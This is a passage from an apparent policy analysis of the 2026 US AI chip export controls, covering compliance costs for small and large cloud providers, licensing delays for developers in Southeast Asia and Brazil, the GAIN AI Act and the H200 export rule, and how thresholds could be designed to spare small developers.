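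Tracing ownership costs more as a provider's number of customers grows, but large providers can save money here too. They can spread the price of a company-ownership database over more customers, and they need to trace a multinational only once to serve it in twenty countries.

The linked data centre test requires a provider to track restricted customers' compute across all the sites that work together. Most of the expense is in designing the tracking system, and adding another site later costs much less. A provider with one site can usually skip this step. However, small providers that connect their sites to pool capacity might count as linked, and would then have to share information about their customers.

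**All the inputs in the example below are assumptions**, chosen to show how costs change with a provider's size. The small provider has 2,000 H100s at two sites and 50 business customers. The large one has 500,000 H100s at 40 sites and 5,000 business customers. Both charge $2 an hour and rent out their chips 70% of the time.

| Annual amount | Small provider | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $24.5 million | $6.1 billion |
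| Compliance staff at $200,000 each | $400,000 (2 people) | $8 million (40 people) |
| Lawyers | $300,000 | $3 million |
| Screening software and ownership data | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Ownership checks at $2,000 per customer | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Review of linked sites | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Total compliance cost | $950,000 | $25 million |
| Share of revenue | 3.9% | 0.4% |

The large provider has 250 times the small provider's revenue but only about 26 times its compliance cost. The exact percentages depend on the assumptions, but even with only one compliance employee and $100,000 of legal advice, the small provider would spend 2.2% of its revenue on compliance, more than five times the large provider's share.

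The smallest providers may avoid most of this burden. A data centre with 758 H100s or fewer cannot exceed the rental limit even if it rents every chip to Chinese companies, unless it is linked to other sites. The burden is heaviest just above that size. At the same prices, a provider with slightly more than 758 H100s would earn about $9.3 million a year, and a compliance bill of $950,000 would take about 10% of it. A provider that size has a reason to stay under the limit, or to grow quickly so that compliance takes a smaller share of its earnings.

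A provider that refuses Chinese customers avoids the cost of applying for licences, but it still has to find out which customers are Chinese. It may also lose more in rent than it spends on compliance. In the example, a customer renting 200 chips brings in 10% of the small provider's revenue, or about $2.5 million a year. Losing the same customer would barely affect the large provider's revenue.

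Mistakes are also more dangerous for a small company. BIS says it may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. A company that only rents out AI chips has little other business to rely on if it can no longer buy them.

### Business that the controls created

Small providers have also benefited from the controls. Local operators in South-East Asia gained Chinese customers that might otherwise have bought chips and built their own clusters. Garcia Herrero cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rentals abroad provide 23% of China's computing power in 2026. About two-thirds of this rental demand goes to South-East Asia.

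Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese, which is unlikely. Even the lower estimate means local operators had come to depend heavily on business that American policy helped create.

Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed documents that show about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A Singapore unit of Alibaba, which appears often in the documents, paid billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreed to use computing capacity through 2028.

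The $13.3 billion combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, including about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so it does not measure the company's sales. But deposits this large helped Megaspeed obtain hardware that few young cloud companies could have financed alone. Without the controls, Alibaba would have had much less reason to pay another company to hold the chips.

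These earlier gains offset some of the losses since November for providers with Chinese customers. A provider that grew by serving those customers has lost business that it gained because of the first chip controls. It could still end up worse off than if there had been no controls, if it signed long leases and took out loans expecting the rentals to remain legal. Small providers that never had Chinese customers gained much less, yet those above the rental limit now have to pay for the same checks.

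The November rule does not seem to apply to data centres inside the United States. If some of the demand moves there, American providers of any size could gain customers that Malaysian and Japanese providers lose.

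## What do the controls cost developers in third countries?

Developers outside the United States and China had far fewer AI chips than their American competitors long before November 2026, and American export rules explain only a little of the difference. Since 19 November, buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have also needed an American licence for advanced chips. In the first weeks, this requirement has mainly delayed these buyers, lost them bank loans and made them less confident about what they will be able to buy.

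### A shortage older than the controls

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading AI systems. If the same share applied to all AI compute, all other countries together would have had about 2.2 million of the world's 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That is only slightly more than China had alone.

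Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) looked at where AI chips are located and found that the big public cloud companies offered them in only a little over 30 countries. Even a country with many chips may have few available to its own developers. Malaysia, for example, has become one of Asia's main data centre locations, but much of the capacity there serves Chinese and American companies.

Countries where buyers did not need licences help to separate the effect of the controls from the older shortage. German and Japanese companies without Chinese owners have never needed a licence for ordinary purchases under any rule that BIS enforced. They are still far behind American technology companies, mainly because the American companies have spent so much more. Locally owned buyers in Malaysia and Brazil did not need such a licence either until November 2026, so direct licensing cannot explain their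 earlier shortage. The controls are a more plausible cause in countries such as Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, where buyers have needed licences since 2023, although developers there also need money, electricity and engineers.

Free trade in chips would not make most of these countries competitive at training the largest models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. A university group or start-up usually needs much less compute, perhaps to adapt an existing model to a local language or run one on its own premises. The new licence requirement also covers purchases for these projects.

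### What needs a licence in the five countries

The requirement applies to chips above the 3A090 limits and to servers containing them, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. It covers sales within each country as well as imports. A developer with no Chinese or other embargoed-country parent faces the following position:

| What the developer does | American licence |
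|---|---|
| Buys a new server above the chip limits | Needed |
| Buys a used one from another local company | Needed |
| Rents computing time from a data centre | Not needed by the renter |
| Keeps using chips it already owns | Not needed |
| Buys chips below the limits, including most gaming cards | Not needed |

A start-up that rents everything therefore does not need to file an application. It may even benefit for a while, because providers that lose Chinese customers could lower their prices to attract others. The benefit will be smaller if the providers sell their chips instead.

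The November rule appears to have no exemption for small orders, so a university in Jakarta or São Paulo that wants its own hardware would need a licence for even one server with eight B300s. That server could hold Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. At four bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and the server has about 2.3 terabytes of fast memory. The chips would cost about $320,000 at $40,000 each.

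The seller normally applies for the licence, but the buyer has to explain who owns the company, where the server will go and what it will be used for. A small buyer also has to find a seller willing to go through the application for one machine.

National computing projects buy more, which makes them attractive customers, but they take years to build. A licence covers particular products and quantities, so a government that switches to a newer chip halfway through may have to apply again. If a national centre later gives part of its cluster to a university, that transfer within the country also needs a licence. The centre can avoid this by keeping the machines and giving the university's researchers remote access.

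### The risk of diversion

BIS justifies the requirement by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries. Diversion means chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a forbidden one. A licence application lets officials examine the buyer before the chips leave the factory, which is much easier than tracing the chips afterwards.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for this risk. Trade figures suggest that many AI servers reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia, and the disputed Megaspeed case involves a Singaporean company. The concern is therefore reasonable for those three countries, even though most buyers there have done nothing wrong, but the public evidence for including Brazil is much weaker.

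Developers elsewhere cannot assume that they will stay exempt. The BIS rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. It also lists penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. A start-up could therefore lose access to chips because its government failed to catch smugglers. Congress may also add restrictions. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to add export control measures to the annual defence bill.

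### The first reactions

Data centre projects in Malaysia began to suffer before there was a rule. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that, by bankers' estimate, about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled. Lenders were reacting to the smuggling investigation and the possibility of new controls. For a project that depends on borrowed money, an expected licence requirement can be almost as costly as an actual one.

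Shares in Malaysian data centre companies fell on 17 November, the day after the rule became public. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that MN Holdings lost as much as 19.35% during the day. Investors were reacting to two measures at once. A fall in demand from Chinese tenants would hurt data centre companies even if every local buyer received its licence promptly, so the drop in share prices is weak evidence of the cost to local developers.

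AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators on 18 November to comply with the US rules. The country had attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and defying Washington would have put more of it at risk. But the government did not yet know exactly what compliance involved. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. The next day, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a call for clearer guidance and support for companies that need licences.

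By 1 December the problem was enforcement. Johari said that Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of who bought advanced chips and had asked the United States for importers' names, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Since July 2025 exporters have needed a Malaysian permit to send American AI chips out of the country. Officials can use the permits to check exporters who declare what they are shipping, but they still have no list of who has the chips. The new American licence applications will contain much of this information. BIS could share it, although American law keeps applications confidential unless the government finds that releasing them is in the national interest.

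Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes Anwar describing a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. BIS's summary of the November rule contains no such condition and deals mainly with chips going into data centres. Anwar may have been describing a separate trade negotiation. Either way, a Malaysian company would have learned little about its obligations from the speech. On 6 December Anwar called the situation worrying but under control and said two ministers would assess the impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

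Singapore tried to keep access for its own companies. In a joint statement on 17 November, two ministries said they were consulting affected businesses and discussing the rule with American officials, including how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) also quotes their warning to companies that use their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. An arrangement for trusted companies could spare honest developers most of the delay. But if it requires expensive security and audits, it will help Singapore's largest companies more than its start-ups.

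This evidence all comes from governments, bankers and investors in two of the five countries, and it doesn't measure how many chips local start-ups or universities have gone without.

### How long a licence takes

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an export licence application in the 2023 financial year, according to figures Reuters reported in August 2025. It refused 2% of nearly 38,000 applications. These figures cover every kind of controlled product, so they are only a rough guide to applications for AI chips, which several departments may want to examine. A 1995 executive order tells agencies to settle applications within 90 days or refer them to the president, but time spent waiting for information from the applicant does not count towards the limit.

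By the summer of 2025, thousands of applications were stuck because of turmoil at BIS, according to the same Reuters report, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Such delays could happen again, but the report doesn't cover waiting times in late 2026. It is too early to judge the new requirement by licensing decisions, because an application filed on 19 November 2026 would not reach the old 38-day average until 27 December.

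The number of applications could rise quickly. If 100 of Malaysia's 117 approved projects each needed five licences a year, they would send BIS 500 applications a year, almost a third of the 1,600 it expected annually from its entire original 2022 chip requirement. The actual number depends on how many projects have American owners and how many shipments each licence covers.

Checking what happens after delivery takes staff too. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australasia. The Government Accountability Office had found the agency stretched even before it had to license exports to five more countries. Moving staff from inspections to licensing may get honest buyers their chips sooner, but smugglers will face fewer checks, and moving staff the other way will lengthen the queue for licenses.

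In May 2025 President Trump and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a plan for very large imports of Nvidia chips, but G42, the Emirati company at the centre of the plan, waited about six months for authorisation. BIS issued licences for American companies' projects in the UAE in the autumn. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each.

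G42 waited six months despite having its government's support and a deal announced by the president. Part of the delay was reportedly over how much the Emirates would invest in the United States in return. A university or start-up cannot offer such an investment, but its order is also unlikely to become part of a diplomatic negotiation, so BIS might decide on it faster.

A six-month wait would be expensive for a small company. Suppose a Thai start-up orders 64 H100s for $1.6 million and has to rent the same number at $2 an hour until they arrive:

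64 × $2 × 24 × 182 ≈ $560,000

The rent comes to 35% of the purchase price. The start-up would recover some of this because the chips it buys after the six-month wait would be newer and last longer. If it needs its own hardware, for example because a hospital will not let patient records leave the building, it cannot recover the lost time. At recent growth rates, the world's largest training runs would more than double in size during the wait.

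### Will countries turn to Chinese chips?

Critics of the controls argue that uncertainty about the rules will eventually drive other countries to Chinese suppliers. A government planning a national computing centre needs to know it can buy replacement parts and more chips for years. If Washington can change the rules at any time, a supplier that needs no American approval looks safer. Engineers then adapt their software to the new hardware, which makes switching back expensive. *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, describes the pressure on South-East Asian countries to align their technology with either the United States or China.

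The political motive is real, but China has few AI chips to sell. If Huawei exported 5% of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, that would be about 75,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s. Malaysia's planned data centres alone could power roughly 2 million H100s, so these exports would fill about 2% of that capacity. Even Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill less than half of it.

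Chinese chips could still matter for small public projects. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026. At the average speed of Huawei's current output, they would equal about 1,800 H100s. That is a large cluster for a national research programme and aSmall order for Huawei, and Beijing might well supply it for political reasons. The minister's office withdrew the announcement a day later, which suggests that Malaysia also worried about the American reaction.

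Buyers of Chinese chips can also fall foul of American law. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break its rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the necessary licence. A bank or university with American partners would have to take that risk seriously. Korean and European chips made with American technology can need the same licence as Nvidia's.

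Building national infrastructure gives a country more control over its data and over who may use the machines, but it doesn't remove the need for a licence if the machines contain Nvidia chips. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries run models on their own hardware, share facilities with their neighbours and negotiate guaranteed access, because few could afford to train leading models themselves. Shared facilities could also help with licensing, since a regional centre can apply once and give remote access to universities in several countries.

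Developers can switch to Chinese models much more easily than to Chinese chips. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to foreigners, and the company disabled them for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. A developer that had downloaded an open-weight Chinese model could have kept running it on the American chips it already owned. For now, countries that want to depend less on Washington are more likely to change their models than their chips, though that could change if Huawei makes many more chips.

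## Do the controls help or hurt American start-ups and universities?

American start-ups and universities need no export licence to buy or rent AI chips at home, so the controls affect them mainly through the market. They could gain if chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China go to American buyers instead, but lose if chipmakers earn less and so develop and build fewer new chips. Nvidia legally exported so few advanced chips to China in 2026 that those sales can explain very little of the chip shortage in the United States. Researchers have measured how export controls affect companies that sell the restricted goods, but not the start-ups and universities that use those goods.

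### Chips kept at home and sales lost abroad

The argument that controls help American users depends on a fixed supply of chips. If buyers want more chips than TSMC can make this year, every chip sold to a Chinese company leaves one fewer for everybody else. Banning that sale frees the chip for another buyer, perhaps an American start-up. But the ban helps American buyers only if they want that particular chip, or if the factory can quickly make one they do want.

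People who argue that the controls hurt American users assume that chip supply depends on chipmakers' revenue. A chipmaker that loses its Chinese customers has less money for research and less reason to order factory capacity, so a few years later American buyers get fewer or slower chips. The argument holds only if the chipmaker cannot find other customers for what it would have sold to China.

The controls are unlikely to both free up many chips for American start-ups and cost Nvidia much revenue. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell a chip barred from China to someone else at nearly the same price, so it loses little revenue. If it can't find another buyer, American start-ups probably weren't short of that chip. The H20 was close to the second case, since the 2025 ban on its export cost Nvidia $4.5 billion without giving American users many chips they wanted.

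ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants as few chip controls as possible, estimates how lost sales could reduce research. American chipmakers spent 17.7% of their revenue on research and development in 2024. If they lost all $77 billion of their sales to China and kept spending the same share, their research budgets would fall by:

$77 billion × 0.177 ≈ $14 billion

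That is about a quarter of what they spent that year. But the estimate is for a complete break with China, which the United States has not attempted, and it includes sensors, memory and other chips that the AI controls mostly don't cover. If the companies lost a quarter of their Chinese sales, research spending would fall by about $3 billion. The model also assumes that they find no replacement customers, which seems very unlikely for AI chips during a shortage.

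### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It was meant to give American buyers a legal claim to chips before buyers in China. *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), in the Congressional Record, says that "small businesses, startups, and universities" should be in the best position to benefit from AI. It also says that Americans wait many months for the latest chips while chipmakers sell to embargoed countries, but gives no figures for the wait.

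A company that wanted to sell advanced chips to an embargoed country, or to a country hosting its military or intelligence facilities, would have had to certify that:

- it had announced the price and quantity and given American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms
- it had given preference to the Americans who asked
- it had no backlog of American requests for the same chip or a comparable one
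- it could not foresee that the sale would create a backlog or reduce production for American buyers
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms

BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certificate. The Act counted memory speed as well as processing performance, so it covered the H20.

Parts of the Senate text would have helped small buyers. They could have asked for some of the chips in an order, and the government would have had to set up a website where several small requests could add up to the full quantity. A university might have bought 16 chips at the price per chip that Nvidia had agreed with a Chinese company for an order of 10,000.

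The House version would have been harder for start-ups and universities to use. The text published by the House Select Committee on the CCP, *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), gave an American buyer 15 business days to take "material steps" towards completing the purchase. A large cloud company can do that easily, but a start-up may have to raise money first and a university may have to follow lengthy purchasing rules. The bill also barred officials from choosing between American buyers, so if Microsoft and a start-up wanted the same chips, Nvidia could sell them all to Microsoft.

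The ban on backlogs would probably have restricted exports more than the right of first refusal would have. The House bill counted as a backlog any formal request that the seller could not fill within its usual delivery time. One delayed order from a large American company could therefore have blocked a sale to China, even if start-ups got no chips as a result.

Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. The company had Chinese sales to protect, but the bill's supporters offered no public data to contradict its claims, and only Nvidia can see its full order book.

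Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a law firm alert, reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans to drop the Act. The administration wanted American chips to spread through world markets and feared that the Act would conflict with its recent agreements on sales to China. Sacks argued that China was quickly becoming less dependent on American chips.

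Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) predicts that Chinese customers would offer less for chips if an American buyer could take over the deal at the last moment. Public notices would also show foreign competitors what American chipmakers were charging. Both effects would hurt Nvidia, but a lower price would help American start-ups, which could buy on the same terms. Brookings is more convincing when it criticises the requirement to foresee a backlog up to 12 months ahead. Officials could easily decide afterwards that a company should have predicted a shortage, even if a factory problem had caused it.

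The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes broad export controls, argues in *The GAIN AI Act in Context* that the Act misunderstands why start-ups lack chips. The chips exist, but the largest cloud companies buy most of them, and start-ups face high costs, unclear prices and long waits. This is a good reason to doubt that giving all American buyers first refusal would help small ones much. The think tank's warning that South Korean companies could gain $21 billion of American chipmakers' sales is weaker, because that figure matches ITIF's scenario of a complete break with China, in which most of the Korean gain comes from memory chips.

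The Senate included the Act in its version of the defence bill, but the House did not, and Congress left it out of the final law in December 2025.

### The domestic supply conditions for H200 exports

A month later, BIS put a weaker form of the same idea into its rule on H200 exports, which took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule lets exporters apply to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS reviews applications case by case if the exporter certifies that the sale will not harm American supply. Otherwise, the presumption is that BIS will refuse.

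| | GAIN AI Act, Senate amendment (not enacted) | H200 rule, as published on 15 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First offer to American buyers | At least 15 business days | None |
| American orders | No present or foreseeable backlog | No delay to existing or new orders, allowing for normal delivery times |
| Factory capacity | No foreseeable reduction for American buyers | No diversion from similar or better chips for users in the United States |
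| Limit on quantity | None | Exports to China and Macau of at most half the product's TPP shipped to American customers |
| Small buyers | Can ask for part of an order | Not mentioned |

The limit on quantity caps a company's exports of a chip at half the number it has sold at home since the product came out. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers for use in the United States, it could export up to 300,000. To export a million, the most the Institute for Progress thought the rule might allow, it would need two million domestic shipments.

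The rule does little for a start-up that rents its chips. It protects "customers in the United States" from delays, and when a start-up rents from Microsoft, Microsoft is Nvidia's customer. As long as Microsoft gets its chips on time, Nvidia can meet the condition no matter how much the start-up pays or how long it waits. A company that buys its own chips gets more protection, but if the normal delivery time is nine months, a nine-month wait does not count as a delay. The rule gives American buyers no way to see or challenge an exporter's certificate, although BIS says it will routinely check the contents.

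BIS did not analyse how the rule would affect small businesses, and did not have to, because it could issue the rule without proposing it first. It expected the new policy to add 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of work in total, or 17 minutes per application. Seventeen minutes might be enough to fill in a form, but not to show that an export will not delay any American orders.

A 25% import duty, which President Trump announced on 14 January, may give American buyers a small advantage. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains that the duty applies to certain advanced chips unless importing them helps build up the American technology supply chain. Chips bound for China have to enter the United States for testing before export, so Nvidia can earn more from an exempt American customer who pays the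 same price.

BIS also argued the opposite, that sales to China help American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, said in a press release (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule therefore allows the sales for their revenue but sets conditions in case they reduce supply at home.

These conditions have hardly been tested, partly because China was "rejecting" the H200, in Sacks's word (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). About 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November, less than 0.2% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

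A million H200s would have been only about 4% of that output. If supply is fixed and rents rise by 1% to 2% for every 1% of chips that leave the market, exporting a million would raise rents outside China by about 4% to 9%, and exporting 40,000 would raise them by less than half a percent. This relation between supply and rents is an assumption, but rents would have to be many times more sensitive to supply for the actual H200 exports to matter much to an American start-up.

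### What happened to American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024, revised 2025) examines American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had placed on its restricted lists. It compares each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers, and measures how the difference between the two groups changed in the three years after a listing. This design removes the effect of events that hit both groups equally, such as a recession.

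| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change |
|---|---|
| Share price in the 20 days after the announcement | 2.5% lower than market movements would predict |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

The share price result covers 156 suppliers from 2010 to 2022. They lost an average of $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Suppliers also ended relationships with Chinese companies not on the lists, probably because they feared those companies would pass on restricted goods. Banks lent the suppliers less in term loans and charged higher interest.

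The result most relevant to start-ups is that suppliers did not gain American customers. They should have if goods barred from China simply went to buyers at home. However, most of these suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery, and there is no sign that Americans were waiting to buy their products as they were with AI chips after 2022. Existing customers might also have bought more, which a count of customers would not show.

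CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending at the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor share index in the two years before and after each set of controls. It used the companies' statements to investors to decide which of them the controls had affected. After BIS restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies. After the October 2022 controls, it rose by 68% at affected companies and 27% at the others.

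This does not mean that the controls increased research. The companies that lost Chinese sales also made chips and equipment for AI data centres, and demand for those grew enormously after 2022. Without the controls, their spending might have risen by more than 68%. CSIS names the AI boom and government subsidies as possible explanations. Patent applications from 2022 were not yet usable as evidence, because applications stay unpublished for 18 months. The study does show that losing Chinese sales did not force these companies to cut research.

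Work from 2025 and 2026 adds to the evidence on sellers:

- Compton (2026), in *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity*, an undergraduate thesis, compared companies exposed to the October 2022 controls with others and found no significant effect on their research spending or on intangible assets such as patents. A study can fail to find a significant effect because the effect is small or because the data are too noisy.
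- Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper, used monthly trade data for 2017 to 2024. They estimate that four rounds of controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. They also cite a separate study in which innovation fell at American suppliers of restricted products, contrary to what CSIS and Compton found.
- Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper, studied American restrictions on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected companies also exported less of their other products, sold less to other countries and had lower average payrolls.
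- Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, found that mutual funds holding affected suppliers' shares had lower returns and more volatile ones. Fund managers responded by selling shares in companies that export to China.

Together, these studies show fairly clearly that controls can be expensive for exporters. Their findings on innovation conflict, and the most encouraging results come from companies that were growing quickly because of AI.

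### Why these results do not settle the question for start-ups

Most AI start-ups and universities use chips but do not sell them, so they can benefit from what hurts a chipmaker. If a chipmaker loses Chinese buyers and has unsold stock, it may cut prices at home. An American start-up then pays less in the same year that the chipmaker's revenue, profit and share price fall. If the chipmaker later cuts research, the start-up may lose out several years after the period the studies cover.

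Supplier data also don't show who gets the chips. If Nvidia replaced every lost Chinese sale with a larger order from Amazon, its accounts would show no damage, but they wouldn't show whether start-ups could rent clusters more easily.

Start-ups that design chips are an exception, because the controls affect them as sellers. Such a company may have only one product and a few possible large customers, so a ban on selling to one country can remove much of its market. Basker and Kamal find that the companies exporting controlled products differ widely in size, so an average for all exporters may describe a small one poorly.

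### What small users pay for chips

Renting AI chips was expensive in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers of newer AI cloud companies paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October. The median advertised price was $3.53 across 36 listings from 34 providers. At $2.74 an hour, the 70 million H100-hours needed for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $190 million.

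The gap between actual and advertised prices may matter to small customers. A start-up that reserves hundreds of chips for a year can negotiate, but a research group that needs eight chips for a few months is more likely to pay the listed price. With a $100,000 grant, the group could rent eight H100s for 190 days at $2.74 an hour each, but only about 148 days at $3.53.

Newer chips cost much more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied rents on 28 November of $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. The B200 costs about 3.5 times as much to rent as an H100 but does only about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. This comparison is rough because the B200 and H100 prices come from different measures, six weeks apart. It suggests that users who can work with older chips get better value from them, while those who need the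 B200's extra memory pay a large premium.

Prices were rising before the November rule. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices* (Scott, 2026). After such an increase, a fixed budget buys about 15% to 17% less computing time. On-demand customers, who have no long contract, pay the higher rates immediately.

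Waiting times and university access are harder to measure than rents. The GAIN AI Act and the American Action Forum both describe long waits for hardware, but neither measures how long start-ups or universities wait. Commercial rents do not show exactly what researchers pay, because universities can also get free computing time through public programmes. Once a laboratory has used up that time, it has to rent on the commercial market.

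Licensed H200 exports to China were negligible in 2026, yet rental prices still rose for American users, which is good evidence that exports to China did not cause most of the scarcity. The controls had not made chips plentiful in the United States, though prices might have been even higher if Nvidia had been free to sell its newest chips to Chinese companies.

### Other reasons why chips are scarce

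The largest American companies order chips in huge quantities and well in advance. If 100,000 chips barred from China were divided the way the world's AI compute was at the end of 2025, the five largest companies would get 71,000. Start-ups would still benefit from the chips that cloud companies rented out, but not from those they kept for their own models. When a large cloud company is short of capacity, it can also decide which customers get it first.

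Memory can limit production even when TSMC has spare factory space. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and each B300 has 288, so the memory in 100,000 exported H200s would be enough for about 49,000 B300s. The American Action Forum cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain that AI could raise demand for some components by another 30% by 2026. The H200 rule forbids exporters to divert foundry capacity from American users but does not mention memory. An exporter would still break the rule's condition against delays if a memory shortage delayed an American order.

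Electricity and buildings can matter more than chips. Brookings quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said in October 2025 that the company had lacked "the space or the power", not processors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also named power as the likely bottleneck but expected that chips might later take its place. More chips are of little use to such a company until it has the space and power to run them. A university that wants eight H100s needs only about 11 kilowatts, so its problem is more likely to be the price.

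No study appears to have isolated the effect of export controls on American start-ups or universities. This is difficult mainly because a new control affects the whole American market at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers could compare rents for the H200, which Nvidia can sell to China with a licence, with rents for the B200, which remains under a presumption of denial. But 40,000 exported H200s are probably too few to cause a visible difference.

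The remote access rule of November 2026 may be a better test, because Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100 equivalents abroad. If data centres in South-East Asia lose those tenants and sell the chips to American companies, rents in the United States could fall. If the tenants move to data centres inside the United States, they will compete with American start-ups and rents could rise. In the week to 28 November, the first full week after the rule took effect, rents rose for the B200 and fell for the B300, so it is too early to tell which effect is larger.

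## How could the rules be designed to cost smaller developers less?

Governments could spare most small developers any paperwork by counting only a company's own training towards a threshold, and by making cloud providers check only customers who rent a lot of compute. But officials would then miss some dangerous models that cost little to make and some customers who split their work among providers. Public computing programmes and cheap location checks on chips have smaller drawbacks, but neither is yet large or mature enough to replace the existing rules.

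### Which thresholds would cover a small start-up?

Suppose a start-up with 12 employees and $3 million in annual revenue downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It fine-tunes the model to find security flaws in software, using 10^23 operations. The fine-tuning takes about 70,000 H100-hours, which cost about $190,000 at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour.

| Threshold design | Is the start-up covered? | Main weakness |
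|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, counting only its own training | No | Misses dangerous changes that need little compute |
| 10^26 operations, counting the original model too | Yes | Covers harmless fine-tuning as well |
| 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | No | Misses rich companies with little revenue |
| A test of dangerous capabilities | Yes, if the model scores above the limit | The developer learns the answer late and may have to pay for the test |
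| 10^26 operations, revised every six months | Only if the threshold falls a thousandfold | Developers have to plan around a moving limit |

The most important choice is whether to count the compute used to train the original model. The start-up added only 0.05% to that compute, yet a rule that counts the total would treat the start-up like the laboratory that built the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations.

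This is a sensible line for duties such as documenting how a model was trained, because the start-up can't know what the original developer did. But it is a poor way to judge how dangerous a model is, as the $200 experiment on Llama 2 Chat showed. This start-up is deliberately improving a skill that attackers also want.

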